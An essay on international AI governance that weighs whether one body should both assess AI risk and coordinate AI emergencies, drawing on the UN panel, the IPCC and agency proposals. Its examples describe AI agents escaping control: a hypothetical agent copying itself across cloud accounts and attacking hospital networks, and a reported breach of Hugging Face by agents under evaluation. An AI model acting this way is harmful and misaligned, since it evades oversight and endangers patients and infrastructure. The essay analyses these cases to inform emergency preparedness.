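# Should One International Body Both Advise on AI Risk and Coordinate Responses to AI Emergencies?

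## The two tasks and the bodies that exist today

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on networks that cross borders, and the harm they do can too. Since 2023, governments have been discussing, and partly building, international institutions to deal with this. They want help with two tasks. The first is scientific assessment, which means regular expert reports to governments on what researchers know about AI's capabilities and risks. The second is crisis coordination, which means confirming that an emergency is real, alerting governments, and aligning the responses of states, companies and agencies.

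An AI-driven crisis is a fast, cross-border emergency that an AI system causes or makes much worse. It could start with an accident, deliberate misuse, or a loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), an interim report by the UN AI Advisory Body, a group of experts convened by the UN Secretary-General, warns that AI-enabled cyberattacks could hit critical infrastructure and that bots could damage markets and public institutions. It also does not rule out a "rogue AI escaping control".

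Governments could give both jobs to a combined body, a single intergovernmental organisation or panel that states create and that answers to them. They could instead set up separate bodies, each with its own leaders, budget and mandate, or linked bodies, which are separate institutions with agreed rules on alerts, data, staff and who leads. Which arrangement seems sensible depends a good deal on how alike the two jobs are.

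### What an assessment involves

An assessment starts with scoping, which means choosing the questions it will address. The UN General Assembly created the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. The panel's first product, the *Preliminary Report*, covers seven domains, including the science of AI, the economy, human rights and child safety. Covering more domains takes more time or leaves less depth for each. Whoever sets the scope also influences which issues governments hear about.

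The experts then gather evidence, mostly by reading other researchers' published work rather than running their own experiments. The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits the Panel to "synthesizing and analysing existing research".

Next, the experts weigh the evidence, which is the step that takes the most skill. They ask how strong a finding is, whether other results contradict it, and whether specialists disagree because they have different data or different assumptions. This is harder than usual for AI because the systems change while the experts are still reading about the previous ones. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the resulting problem for policymakers, who need evidence to govern but may have missed the moment to act by the time it is clear.

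Reviewers then check the draft for errors and for claims that go beyond the evidence. Assessment bodies differ on who does this. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the usual model for such work, government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. By contrast, the AI panel's findings are not subject to UN review or approval, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Finally, the Panel releases its reports to every member state at the same time, so a country with no AI laboratory reads the same account as one with several.

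### What coordinating a crisis involves

To illustrate the steps of crisis coordination, suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, starts copying itself between cloud accounts in a dozen countries and breaking into hospital networks.

Detection is more likely to come from a cloud company or a hospital's security team than from an international official. Next comes verification, in which investigators must establish that reports from several countries describe one event, that an AI system is behind it and not a criminal gang, and roughly what the system is doing. They can seldom do this from the outside, because they need server logs and probably access to the model.

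Then an authorized person or committee declares an international emergency after judging that events meet an agreed condition, called the trigger. In public health, the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) makes this decision. Alerting means telling the governments that need to know, through contacts who can be reached at night. Under a 1986 convention, a state must notify countries that a nuclear accident might affect, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

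Joint action stops the harm. In the invented case, cloud companies suspend accounts, the developer withdraws the model, and national agencies help hospitals rebuild their systems. The order matters because a company that closes an account too early may alert the agent or destroy evidence that another country needs. Meanwhile, patients and hospital managers need public instructions that don't reveal how to repeat the attack. After the danger has passed, an inquiry works out what happened and what should change.

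Of these steps, declaring, alerting and acting are jobs for officials. Verification and inquiry are largely scientific work, and this is where the two tasks overlap. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has already done something close to an inquiry, in a September 2026 brief on a breach of the company Hugging Face by AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI. The panel announced the brief in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

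### Where the tasks differ

| | Scientific assessment | Crisis coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Months to a year for each report | Hours to days |
| Evidence | Mostly published research | Logs, model access and early reports, much of it private |
| Secrecy | Low: readers need to check the sources | High at first: details can help an attacker |
| Membership | Independent experts from many countries | Officials and companies able to act on the systems involved |
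| Authority | To inform | To declare and alert, and perhaps to request or order action |

Assessment is much slower than emergency response needs to be. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that the Panel's 40 experts completed their first report in three months. That is quick for an assessment but far too slow for an emergency involving tools which, as the UN AI Advisory Body put it, "can proliferate across the globe at the stroke of a key". A body can keep a long cycle for its main report and write short papers on pressing issues in between, as the Panel did with its September brief. But even that brief came weeks after the breach, when the incident was over.

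Advising on AI risk requires more openness than coordinating emergency responses. Outsiders trust an assessment because they can check its sources. If it relies on confidential logs from three companies, readers have to accept its findings without checking them. A coordinator that published everything it received would reveal vulnerabilities that attackers could still exploit, and companies would soon stop sending it information.

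The two tasks also need different members. The UN General Assembly allowed no more than two panel members of the same nationality or affiliation, a sensible rule for a group whose findings the whole world is supposed to accept. But the UN AI Advisory Body observed that AI development is concentrated in a small number of companies in an even smaller number of states. Those companies and states are the ones that can switch a system off. A crisis group chosen only for geographic balance could easily leave out the people it needed most, while an assessment panel made up of those people would struggle to look independent.

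The two tasks differ most in the authority they require. The Panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive", so they inform a decision without recommending one. Declaring an emergency is itself a decision, and either a false alarm or a missed emergency could do serious harm. Even a coordinator that couldn't give orders would need recognized authority to declare one.

### How the UN's advisers and scholars sorted the functions

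The UN's plans separated the two tasks from early on. When the UN AI Advisory Body (2023) launched its interim report on 21 December 2023, it presented seven functions for international AI governance as the report's centrepiece. Function 1 was to "assess regularly the future directions and implications of AI", and Function 6 was to "monitor risks, report incidents, coordinate emergency response".

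For function 1, the advisers looked to the IPCC. They wanted an independent, expert-led process that would report "say every six months" and have arrangements with companies for access to information. For function 6, they looked to the IAEA's reporting practices and the WHO's disease surveillance, and called for a global capacity to monitor, report and rapidly respond to threats to international stability.

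In their interim report, the UN's experts left open whether they wanted one institution or several. They wrote that the functions "could be carried out by individual institutions or a network of institutions", and declined to propose any single model at that stage. Their final report, in 2024, favoured a network. The interim report therefore doesn't support either the claim that the experts first planned a combined body or the claim that they rejected the idea.

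The advisers did give a rough estimate of how hard each task would be. In a table of fifteen subfunctions, they estimated that scientific assessment and horizon scanning would take 6 to 12 months to set up, and "stabilization and response" more than 36. The table is a sketch with no method behind the figures, and its entry for scientific assessment oddly describes a review of AI policies. The first estimate was accurate if the count starts at the General Assembly's resolution in August 2025, a little over ten months before the Panel's first report in July 2026. Counting from the advisers' own report, it took more than thirty months. The estimate for emergencies is untested, because no government decision has started work on that task. It also covers a very ambitious job, including "off-switches", and an office that only verified incidents and sent alerts might take much less time to build.

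Scholars have made much the same distinction. In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them into seven models. The first, scientific consensus-building, is meant to give states a shared base of knowledge without telling them how to respond. The fifth, "stabilization and emergency response", covers three jobs: finding systemic weaknesses before they cause accidents, giving early warning and coordinating the response, and building enough transparency between states to avoid an accidental military conflict.

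Scientific consensus-building had attracted far more proposals than emergency response. Maas and Villalobos describe a long line of consensus-building proposals going back to a 2018 French and Canadian plan for an intergovernmental panel on AI. They name only two for emergency response, a foresight observatory and a "Geotechnology Stability Board", loosely like the Financial Stability Board through which finance ministries and central banks watch for systemic risk. With so few proposals, they found little criticism to review and added their own concern that an international response to a misaligned AI system already in use might be far too slow. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho and colleagues, 2023) proposes four institutions, including a commission to build expert consensus and an organisation to set safety standards, but none has emergency response as its purpose.

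This taxonomy shows that the two functions differ, but not that they need separate bodies, since many organisations perform several different functions. Maas and Villalobos ask whether AI might need "hybrid" institutions with a dual mandate like the IAEA's. They also suggest further research on a forum that would combine scientific and political consensus-building, and potentially emergency response. Some of the proposals they review combine parts of both functions. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman's international AI agency would set safety standards, collect information about dangerous systems and give early notice of emergencies. A "Global AI Observatory", proposed by Geoff Mulgan and others, would publish an annual report and keep a standardised database of incidents.

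### What exists in late 2026

Five international arrangements now do some of this work. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created by resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025, has the clearest mandate. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years and must disclose conflicts of interest. Employees of the UN system cannot join. The panel must submit one summary report to the UN each year, may add thematic briefs, and updates the General Assembly up to twice a year.

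The United Nations says more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Panel. The General Assembly appointed the members by vote in February 2026. At their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award laureate, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The Panel published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. The report's central warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities.

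The limits of the Panel's mandate matter as much for the present question. The mandate excludes military AI, so a crisis that began in a weapons system would fall outside it. The General Assembly gave the Panel no right to obtain information from companies, although the advisers of 2023 had wanted arrangements for that. It also provided no new budget, so the Secretary-General must find secretariat support "within existing resources", supplemented by voluntary donations. The word "emergency" does not appear in the resolution. No state or company has to notify the Panel of an incident, and the Panel has no power to declare an emergency and no duty to alert anyone.

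The United Nations repeatedly calls the Panel an "early-warning system", but in disaster work that phrase usually means a service that detects a flood or a tsunami and alerts people in its path. The Panel warns in a looser sense, by telling governments where a trend is heading. Its warning about safeguards is a fair example. Such warnings are useful, but the Panel has no duty officer or list of people to call in an emergency.

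The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of up to two days at which governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss AI policy and hear the Panel's annual report. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The co-chairs found four areas of emerging agreement, none of them about emergencies: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation (UN ODET, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), a review of the participants' statements by three legal scholars, found frequent calls for some coordination of regulation but very little about a forum that could keep AI development from becoming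 a risk to peace or security. A meeting held for at most two days a year also could not handle a crisis that happened at any other time.

The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) is the nearest thing to a permanent staff. It opened on 1 January 2025, succeeding the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy, and focuses on carrying out the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement among UN members on digital cooperation (UN ODET, *A new UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies*, 2025). It coordinates the Panel's secretariat, which also includes staff from two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. In UN ODET's *Who we are*, the office describes itself as a convener whose mandate is to advance "inclusive, rights-based and multi-stakeholder digital cooperation". It is also the UN system's focal point for digital technology. In that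 role it could pass on a message in an emergency, but none of its roles includes a duty to verify an incident or coordinate a response.

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, is produced outside the UN. It grew out of the summit that the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The first full edition appeared in January 2025, with an advisory panel nominated by some 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN, and a second followed in February 2026. The report is a published assessment, and nobody has given its writing team the job of handling incidents.

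The fifth arrangement is the network of national AI institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) lists the functions of the British institute, one of the earliest, as evaluations, research and international coordination. Of the five arrangements, this network's members have the most useful skills for verification, since some of their staff examine frontier models as their job. But the network's founding priorities were research, testing, guidance and inclusion, with no emergency role. Its members had also not settled what information to share with each other. In March 2025, *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) was still offering a "tentative proposal" on what two of the leading institutes should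 share with the rest.

None of the five bodies has emergency duties in its mandate. Four of them produce, support or discuss assessments, and the national institutes supply much of the testing that assessments draw on. Individual governments and companies have their own arrangements for cyber incidents. In a crisis, people would no doubt call one another, but they would be improvising, because nobody has agreed who verifies an AI emergency internationally, who declares it, or who must be told first.

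That could change fairly soon. Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework to manage AI risks, with independent oversight, at a Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November 2026, as EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* reported. He wanted safeguards in place within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). In 2027 the General Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact, and under resolution 79/325 it may then decide whether the terms of reference of the Panel and the Dialogue should continue. Before that, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, which meets in New York on 3 and 4 May, must consult governments on priority areas for international AI governance. A government that wanted to give the Panel emergency duties, or to prevent it from having them, could raise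 the matter in those consultations.

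## The case for one body

On 6 July 2026, the day the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva, Simon Chesterman and Wendy Hall argued that the UN needed to go further and called for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency (*We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, 2026). Both had worked on the UN AI Advisory Body. They were partly answering Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had just proposed a "simple framework" built around a US-led forum. They thought his proposal was better than nothing, but objected that it left out the UN, where every country has a seat.

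Their agency would maintain a global evidence base on AI and help governments learn to regulate it. It would also support common standards for testing models, reporting incidents and monitoring, and run a "trusted forum for sharing frontier-risk information" (frontier risks are those of the most capable models). It would not license every model. The network of national AI institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, could do much of the technical work, and the agency would host it.

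### How far the proposals go

Chesterman and Hall's agency would do scientific assessment and a small part of crisis coordination. It would support standards for incident reports, which means settling what a report should contain, a smaller job than running the office that receives them. They give the agency no role in declaring an emergency, alerting governments or organising a joint response. They list possible first crises, including a cyberattack, a financial shock and a biological incident, to argue for building institutions early enough to prevent one.

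Chesterman had earlier proposed an agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would also have given early notice of emergencies, according to the review by Maas and Villalobos. That proposal still did not include joint action. His newspaper article may omit early notice because it had little room for institutional detail, rather than because he changed his mind.

In May 2023, The Elders, a group of former presidents and senior international officials, called for a treaty to create an AI safety agency. They wanted one or more countries to ask the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on international law, to draft the treaty, with the request going through the General Assembly. Their models were the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA, and they argued that no existing agency had the mandate and expertise needed. The IAEA has emergency duties, but The Elders drew on the nuclear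 example for its safety rules and didn't mention coordinating the response to a crisis.

After the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland who then chaired The Elders, repeated the call for "an international AI safety body" and asked for binding global rules. The group's current page of priorities, *Artificial Intelligence*, uses softer wording, asking governments to work towards a "global norm-setting body". The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*, a joint appeal that Hall also signed, calls for more inclusive dialogue and an essential role for the UN but doesn't name an agency.

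Robinson returned to the subject in September 2026 in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, written with Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. It pointed to nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that the world has governed before. The comparison lends some support to a combined body, because the IAEA and the WHO each do both scientific and emergency work. But it isn't a design for one, since treaties and national authorities do much of the governing in both fields. Robinson and Üzümcü had also signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a 2025 open letter urging governments to agree by the end of 2026 on prohibitions with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The letter leaves open who would enforce them, which is a different job from assessing risks or coordinating a response.

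Others want a single agency mainly for prevention. In *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, Bayer (2025) proposes that the European Union lead the agency's creation. A post on the Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, also takes the IAEA as its starting point and notes that China formally proposed a dedicated AI institution in July 2025.

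Greminger (2026), in *Launch of the report on global compact on extreme AI risks*, described a compact from the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank. It is one of the few plans that mention responding to emergencies. Under the compact, states would agree on definitions of extreme risks, minimum safeguards and "collective response mechanisms". Greminger called it "a rather light form of regulation".

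The best-known calls for an agency cover assessment, standards and prevention in fair detail, but emergencies only briefly. Anyone citing them in favour of a combined body has to supply the case for giving that body emergency coordination as well. Much of that case can be built from these writers' reasons for wanting a single agency.

### The same evidence and the same few experts

The most natural argument is that both tasks use the same data. In the earlier example of an AI agent copying itself between cloud accounts, investigators would want to know whether anyone had seen that model do this in testing, how far it got and what stopped it. An assessment team would already have been collecting those results for its next report. Two institutions would have to ask the same companies for the same material. Companies that share test results usually restrict who may see them, so the emergency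 team might have to get permission during the emergency to read a file that the assessors already had.

The overlap is currently smaller than this example suggests, because the UN's Panel works only from published research. It would grow if governments gave assessors the access to company information that the Advisory Body wanted in 2023. But a company might then show a vulnerability to the agency's emergency staff only if the staff who write the agency's public reports could not see it. The agency would have to keep two separate stores of data, which would remove much of the saving. Common reporting formats and permissions agreed in advance would help more, and two bodies could use those as well as one.

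The argument from scarce experts is stronger. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, used the history of trade, environmental and other international institutions to compare one central AI institution with many. One disadvantage of having many, they observed, is that each must hire its own machine-learning specialists, who are in high demand. The Panel received 2,600 applications for its 40 seats, but a part-time seat on a UN panel attracts many kinds of applicant, and far fewer people can read a frontier model's logs and work out what it did. Most people with that skill probably work for AI companies or national institutes.

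An emergency desk with two specialists on duty around the clock needs about ten people. Each post must be covered 168 hours a week, which takes a little over four people working 40 hours each, or at least five after allowing for holidays, illness and training. If real emergencies come once or twice a year, those ten would spend most of their time waiting, and people that good are unlikely to stay in such a job. In a combined body, they could test models and draft assessments between emergencies, which would also keep their knowledge current.

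The drawback of this arrangement is that in a long crisis the specialists would stop work on the assessment, perhaps for months, just when governments most wanted a careful account of the risk. A combined body could protect some of its scientists from being called away, but every protected post reduces the saving. Separate bodies could also share people through secondments or a reserve list. This would be less reliable, since people on the list would have other employers and might not be free when needed, but it would provide part of the same benefit.

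### Who decides that it is an emergency

Supporters of one body can also argue that emergency decisions depend on scientific work. Verifying an incident is largely a scientific task, and the people best placed to do it have followed the model's capabilities for months. If they work for a separate body, the official responsible for declaring an emergency gets a written summary and can't ask them about the evidence behind it.

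This is right about the facts of an event, but declaring an emergency also means deciding how much risk to accept. Let F be the harm from a false alarm, M the harm from missing a real emergency, and p the probability that the emergency is real. Declaring makes sense when the expected harm from staying silent, p × M, exceeds the expected harm from a false alarm, (1 − p) × F, which happens when p is greater than F / (F + M). If missing an emergency would be fifty times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is about 2 percent, but if it would be only five times as harmful, the threshold rises to about 17 percent.

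Scientists can estimate p, but they have no special standing to settle the ratio between M and F, which depends on whose hospitals lose service and whose companies lose business. Chesterman and Hall similarly write that scientists "cannot be asked to resolve distributional and political questions alone". An agency could therefore have its scientists estimate the probability and its governing states set the threshold in advance.

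The same arithmetic offers some support for keeping the two groups close. An assessment team might reasonably describe a 10 percent chance as unlikely, which could reassure a hurried reader even though it is a strong reason to declare an emergency when the threshold is 2 percent. Scientists who work with emergency staff every week are more likely to know which numbers matter to those staff, and to give a number instead of a word like "unlikely". But they might also start to shade their estimates towards the decision their colleagues want, which is one of the main worries of people who prefer separate bodies. The argument does show that the person who declares an emergency needs fast, direct access to the scientists. A shared employer is one way to provide that, and regular joint exercises could be another.

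### Contacts, lessons and gaps

In an emergency, the coordinator has to reach someone at an AI company who can withdraw a model, and that person has to believe that the caller is genuine and will keep what they hear confidential. That trust takes time to build. People writing a yearly report have many chances to build it when little is at stake, because they keep going back to companies and ministries with questions. An office that handled only emergencies would have fewer reasons to call, and the first serious conversation might take place during a disaster. Chesterman and Hall's forum for frontier-risk information would create a similar habit of regular contact. They describe AI governance as mainly a "public-private problem", in which all states face technology developed in private hands.

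However, the two jobs require different contacts within a company. Assessors mostly deal with researchers and policy staff, while a response team needs security engineers and whoever can authorise a shutdown. A combined body would still have to build relationships with the second group, although the first could provide introductions.

With several bodies, companies can also choose which to take seriously. Cihon and colleagues noted that leading AI firms joined an expert group at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) but did not seem to give UN forums the same priority. A single agency would leave companies fewer alternatives, provided governments backed it. It would also give lobbyists one target, which Cihon and colleagues thought could make the agency easier to capture, meaning to bend towards an industry's interests. But they also warned that with many bodies,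 only the richest companies and states can afford to send people to every meeting.

Incidents also reveal things that laboratory tests miss. In a combined body, the people who handled an attack could tell those writing the next assessment which safeguards had failed, including details too sensitive to publish. The assessors could in turn tell emergency planners which capabilities were likely to appear next. Cihon and colleagues expected a central institution to make better use of foresight because it would have the power to act on what its analysts found.

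The Panel's brief on the Hugging Face breach complicates this argument, because its members drew lessons from the incident without having run the response. But they had to rely on what companies chose to share and could not have demanded the logs. A right of access after an incident would fix that problem, whether the investigators belonged to a combined body or a separate one.

The last argument is that one body would cost less and leave fewer gaps. Cihon and colleagues list the usual savings from centralising: less duplicated work, larger and more efficient secretariats, and fewer meetings for poorer states to attend. They point to environmental policy, where even rich countries struggle to take part in hundreds of overlapping agreements. Divided responsibility has also led to contradictory policies. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of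 hydrofluorocarbons in place of ozone-depleting chemicals, although hydrofluorocarbons are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments took decades to correct this through the protocol's Kigali Amendment.

A similar mismatch could happen in AI if a scientific body treated an escaped agent as an operational matter and a cyber agency treated it as an ordinary break-in. Nobody would then check whether the model could escape again. An institution responsible for both advice and emergency response would have no other body to pass the problem to, though its departments could still pass it to each other if their duties were vague.

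The savings from a merger are probably modest. Merging two bodies saves far less than merging hundreds, and the expensive parts of emergency work, such as a permanent desk, secure communications and exercises, cost about the same whichever body runs them. Clearly assigning emergency coordination to a second institution would also close today's gap, which did not arise because governments split the tasks badly. A single body would be more practical for small countries, which would have only one membership to pay for and one number to call.

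### The price of centralising

Cihon and colleagues wrote in 2020, before ChatGPT or any UN panel on AI existed. They asked whether one institution should govern many AI issues, from driverless cars to autonomous weapons, so their findings don't transfer directly to the narrower question of combining assessment with emergency coordination. They also took no side, and thought a well-designed central body could be valuable but a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation".

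Cihon and colleagues say that centralised institutions can have more influence over states and other organisations, which matters in an emergency. Their example is the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. If an AI agency earned similar standing through years of respected assessments, governments might be readier to act when it declared an emergency. But Cihon and colleagues add that the WTO and other big economic institutions had American support, and that their power may simply have been the power of the states behind them. An AI agency without such backing could not expect the same deference, however good its science was.

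But their two main warnings are that central bodies are slow to create and can be brittle afterwards. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 percent. The trade round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to achieve a 38 percent cut. They argue that talks on new technologies tend to drag when a few states have much more at stake than the rest or when companies know much more than governments, and AI meets both conditions.

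Brittleness here means that the features that make an institution stable and powerful can also stop it from adapting. It may keep serving an old mission after the problem has changed, and if it fails, much more fails with it. A public failure could discredit later and better proposals, while a weak institution that survives can block them because the role is already filled. If a combined body handled an emergency badly, the reputation of its assessments could suffer too.

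They also say that an agreement can seldom have both many members and demanding obligations. In 2015, for example, negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement on climate change so that the United States could join without Senate approval. This trade-off is especially awkward for a combined body. An assessment gains authority from wide membership, and members have to do little more than consider it. An emergency system needs binding promises from a few states and companies to report incidents quickly and open their systems to investigators. Putting both into one founding agreement could deter the states that matter most in a crisis from joining, or weaken the emergency duties until everyone could accept them.

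A 2024 essay from the Carnegie Endowment argued that the challenges were too varied, the actors too different and the geopolitics too complicated for any one global body. It said many people now expected overlapping institutions. Supporters of a combined body can fairly reply that this objection applies to an agency for all of AI. A body concerned only with severe, cross-border risks would have a much narrower subject, even if it both gave advice and coordinated emergency responses. Cihon and colleagues themselves suggest that a central institution could take on a limited set of closely connected, high-risk issues.

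To avoid delay, Chesterman and Hall propose starting with committed states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and responsible companies, which could build legitimacy over time. They name Britain, France, Singapore, India and Japan among the countries able to lead. They consider the United States and China indispensable in the long run but would not wait for either to begin. This seems workable for assessment, since the International AI Safety Report began outside the UN with the support of a few dozen countries. It is much less convincing for emergencies. If a runaway agent came from an American developer and was running on American cloud servers, a coalition without the United States would depend on the goodwill of people who had never agreed to help it. Recruiting the companies directly would partly fix this, but only if they kept their commitments when cooperating went against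 their interests.

To make a central body less brittle, Cihon and colleagues suggest designing it to change, through periodic renegotiation, modular expansion (adding functions one at a time) and sunset clauses, which end a mandate unless members renew it. A combined body could begin with assessment and incident reporting, much as Chesterman and Hall propose, then add verification and alerts once it had the staff and the trust. Members could set a date for reviewing each addition and drop the emergency work if it was harming the science. This would avoid making everything depend on one founding treaty, but it would leave the world without an emergency coordinator during the early years unless an existing organisation filled in. An agency that had spent five years recruiting authors and polishing reports might also have formed habits that made it struggle to respond to emergencies at any hour.

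## The case for separate bodies

People who favor separate bodies usually point to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded it in 1988, and 195 governments now belong to it. It tells governments what scientists know about the climate and has never run an emergency operation.

The IPCC's mandate originally covered recommendations on how to respond to climate change and even elements of a possible treaty, as Hughes (2025) recounts in *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, a study meant to help design a similar panel on drug-resistant infections. In 1990, after the first IPCC report, governments moved the work on responses to a new negotiating committee, which produced the UN's climate convention in 1992. The IPCC kept the science, and its leaders have defended this separation ever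 since.

Governments once combined scientific advice on climate change with policy design, then separated the two within about two years. But that change separated scientists from treaty negotiators. Climate change has no international emergency office, so the IPCC's history can't show whether emergency staff would manage well with their scientists in another institution.

### How the IPCC writes a report

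Each IPCC report starts with scoping, in which experts nominated by governments, observer organisations and the Bureau (the IPCC's elected scientific leaders) draft an outline. Government delegates then decide whether to go ahead with the report, and agree on its outline, schedule and budget, according to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*. Governments therefore influence a report before its authors start writing.

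The IPCC's three working groups write its main reports, which cover the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation (limiting climate change). The Bureau picks authors from lists of nominees, based on expertise and a balance of regions and sexes. More than 700 authors, all unpaid, worked on the sixth assessment, which took from 2015 to 2023 and runs to about 8,000 pages, according to Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues in *Potential futures for the IPCC’s approach to artificial intelligence*.

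IPCC reports go through three rounds of review. Outside experts comment on the first draft. Experts and governments then comment on the second draft and an early version of the summary for policymakers. In the third round, governments comment on the final draft of that summary. Every chapter has at least two review editors, who check that the authors have considered each comment. The IPCC later publishes all the comments and the authors' replies.

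At the end, delegates agree on the summary line by line. The authors stay in the room to make sure changes match the underlying report (IPCC factsheet, 2024). Delegates accept the full report without debating its wording. A cycle normally takes five to seven years.

IPCC reports must inform policy without prescribing it. Under the principles that the IPCC (1998) adopted and has since amended, reports should be "neutral with respect to policy", although they may discuss facts that bear on particular policies. Authors can write that staying under a temperature limit would require emissions to fall by a certain amount, but they can't tell governments to adopt the limit. An oil exporter and a sinking island state can therefore agree on a summary, because accepting it doesn't commit either of them to do anything.

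An emergency role would break that rule, because declaring an emergency means telling governments they should act. The IPCC also has nobody to do emergency work. Its 15 secretariat staff mostly organise meetings and manage funds, its authors have other jobs, and its member governments meet twice a year.

### What government approval buys

Line-by-line approval is tedious, but it gives the summary a standing that ordinary scientific reviews lack. Buck and colleagues argue that a core function of the IPCC is to produce a scientifically authoritative and politically legitimate consensus. Once governments have approved a summary, they are generally not supposed to question it in climate talks, according to *Governmental Approval*, a scholarly chapter on the procedure. Hughes adds that commenting on drafts builds expertise inside ministries and makes officials feel that the result is partly theirs.

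Governments also use the procedure to protect their interests. A researcher who had studied the IPCC for 15 years, writing for Aberystwyth University (2024), described open conflict between scientists and delegates, and whole sections disappearing. Hughes reports that lobbyists from an American industry group also appeared to be slowing the work at a 1995 session through their dealings with the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations. The IPCC then restricted outside groups' right to intervene.

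Governments now disagree even about when the IPCC should publish its next three main reports. In October 2026 they failed to settle the dates for the sixth time in a row, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Many want all three published in time for the 2028 global stocktake, a review of progress under the Paris Agreement. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal supporters of publishing the reports on impacts and mitigation later.

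Both camps in the dispute over the IPCC's timetable argued that their schedule would help developing countries take part, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks. The disagreement therefore isn't simply between friends and enemies of science. Supporters of a slower pace argue that squeezing the work into less than three years to suit the stocktake would itself politicise the science (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*).

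The October meeting also ended without a budget for the rest of the cycle. Governments resumed the meeting online in December, agreed on a budget for 2027 and postponed the timetable decision again, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Anyone proposing emergency duties for a body governed this way would have to explain how it could make decisions overnight when it has repeatedly failed to agree on when to publish its reports.

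The dispute also makes the IPCC a less attractive model for assessing AI. Buck and colleagues warn that the IPCC's pace may feel obsolete once professionals are used to instant answers from AI agents. The UN's AI panel avoids the worst of these problems because it reports every year and governments don't approve its findings. But without that approval, governments are less committed to the findings.

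### Speed and membership

The IPCC's rules show why a consensus procedure is poorly suited to emergency work. Invitations should go out at least six weeks before a session, and major reports should normally reach delegates four weeks before it. An AI agent spreading between cloud accounts could do most of its damage before the invitations were sent.

The IPCC's plenary works by consensus, which makes it too slow to serve as an emergency committee. But a combined body could let one official declare emergencies, as the WHO does, and still use slower, consensus-based methods for its reports. Even the IPCC created an executive committee in 2011 to make decisions between sessions.

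Delegation would not solve the problem of a shared budget. If the same governments had to agree on one budget, a dispute about a scientific report could leave the emergency desk unable to pay its night staff. Reserving money for the emergency desk would prevent this, but a state that wanted leverage over the reports would have a reason to oppose it.

Wide membership raises a similar difficulty. It helps an assessment, but in an emergency, telling 193 governments about an unrepaired software flaw would come close to publishing it, and one of those governments might be responsible for the attack. The coordinator would want to first tell the few states and companies that could stop the harm, and tell others later.

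Supporters of a combined body can answer that large organisations already use small councils. The IAEA has a board of 35 states, and the International Civil Aviation Organization has a council of 36. But if only a small council could read secret logs, other governments might trust the agency's public reports less, because they could reasonably wonder what council members had read before approving them. With two bodies, the one that assesses risk could stay open to all countries while a smaller group handled the secret logs, although the assessors would then know less.

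### An adviser with something to defend

The more basic worry is that a body that coordinates emergency responses has a stake in its own findings about risk. Suppose a combined agency declares an emergency in March over an AI agent that seems to be escaping human control. Cloud companies suspend thousands of accounts at its request, and several hospitals lose their booking systems for a week. By June, the evidence on whether the agent was escaping is mixed. In July, the agency has to estimate in its annual report how likely such escapes are, and a high estimate would help justify its decision in March.

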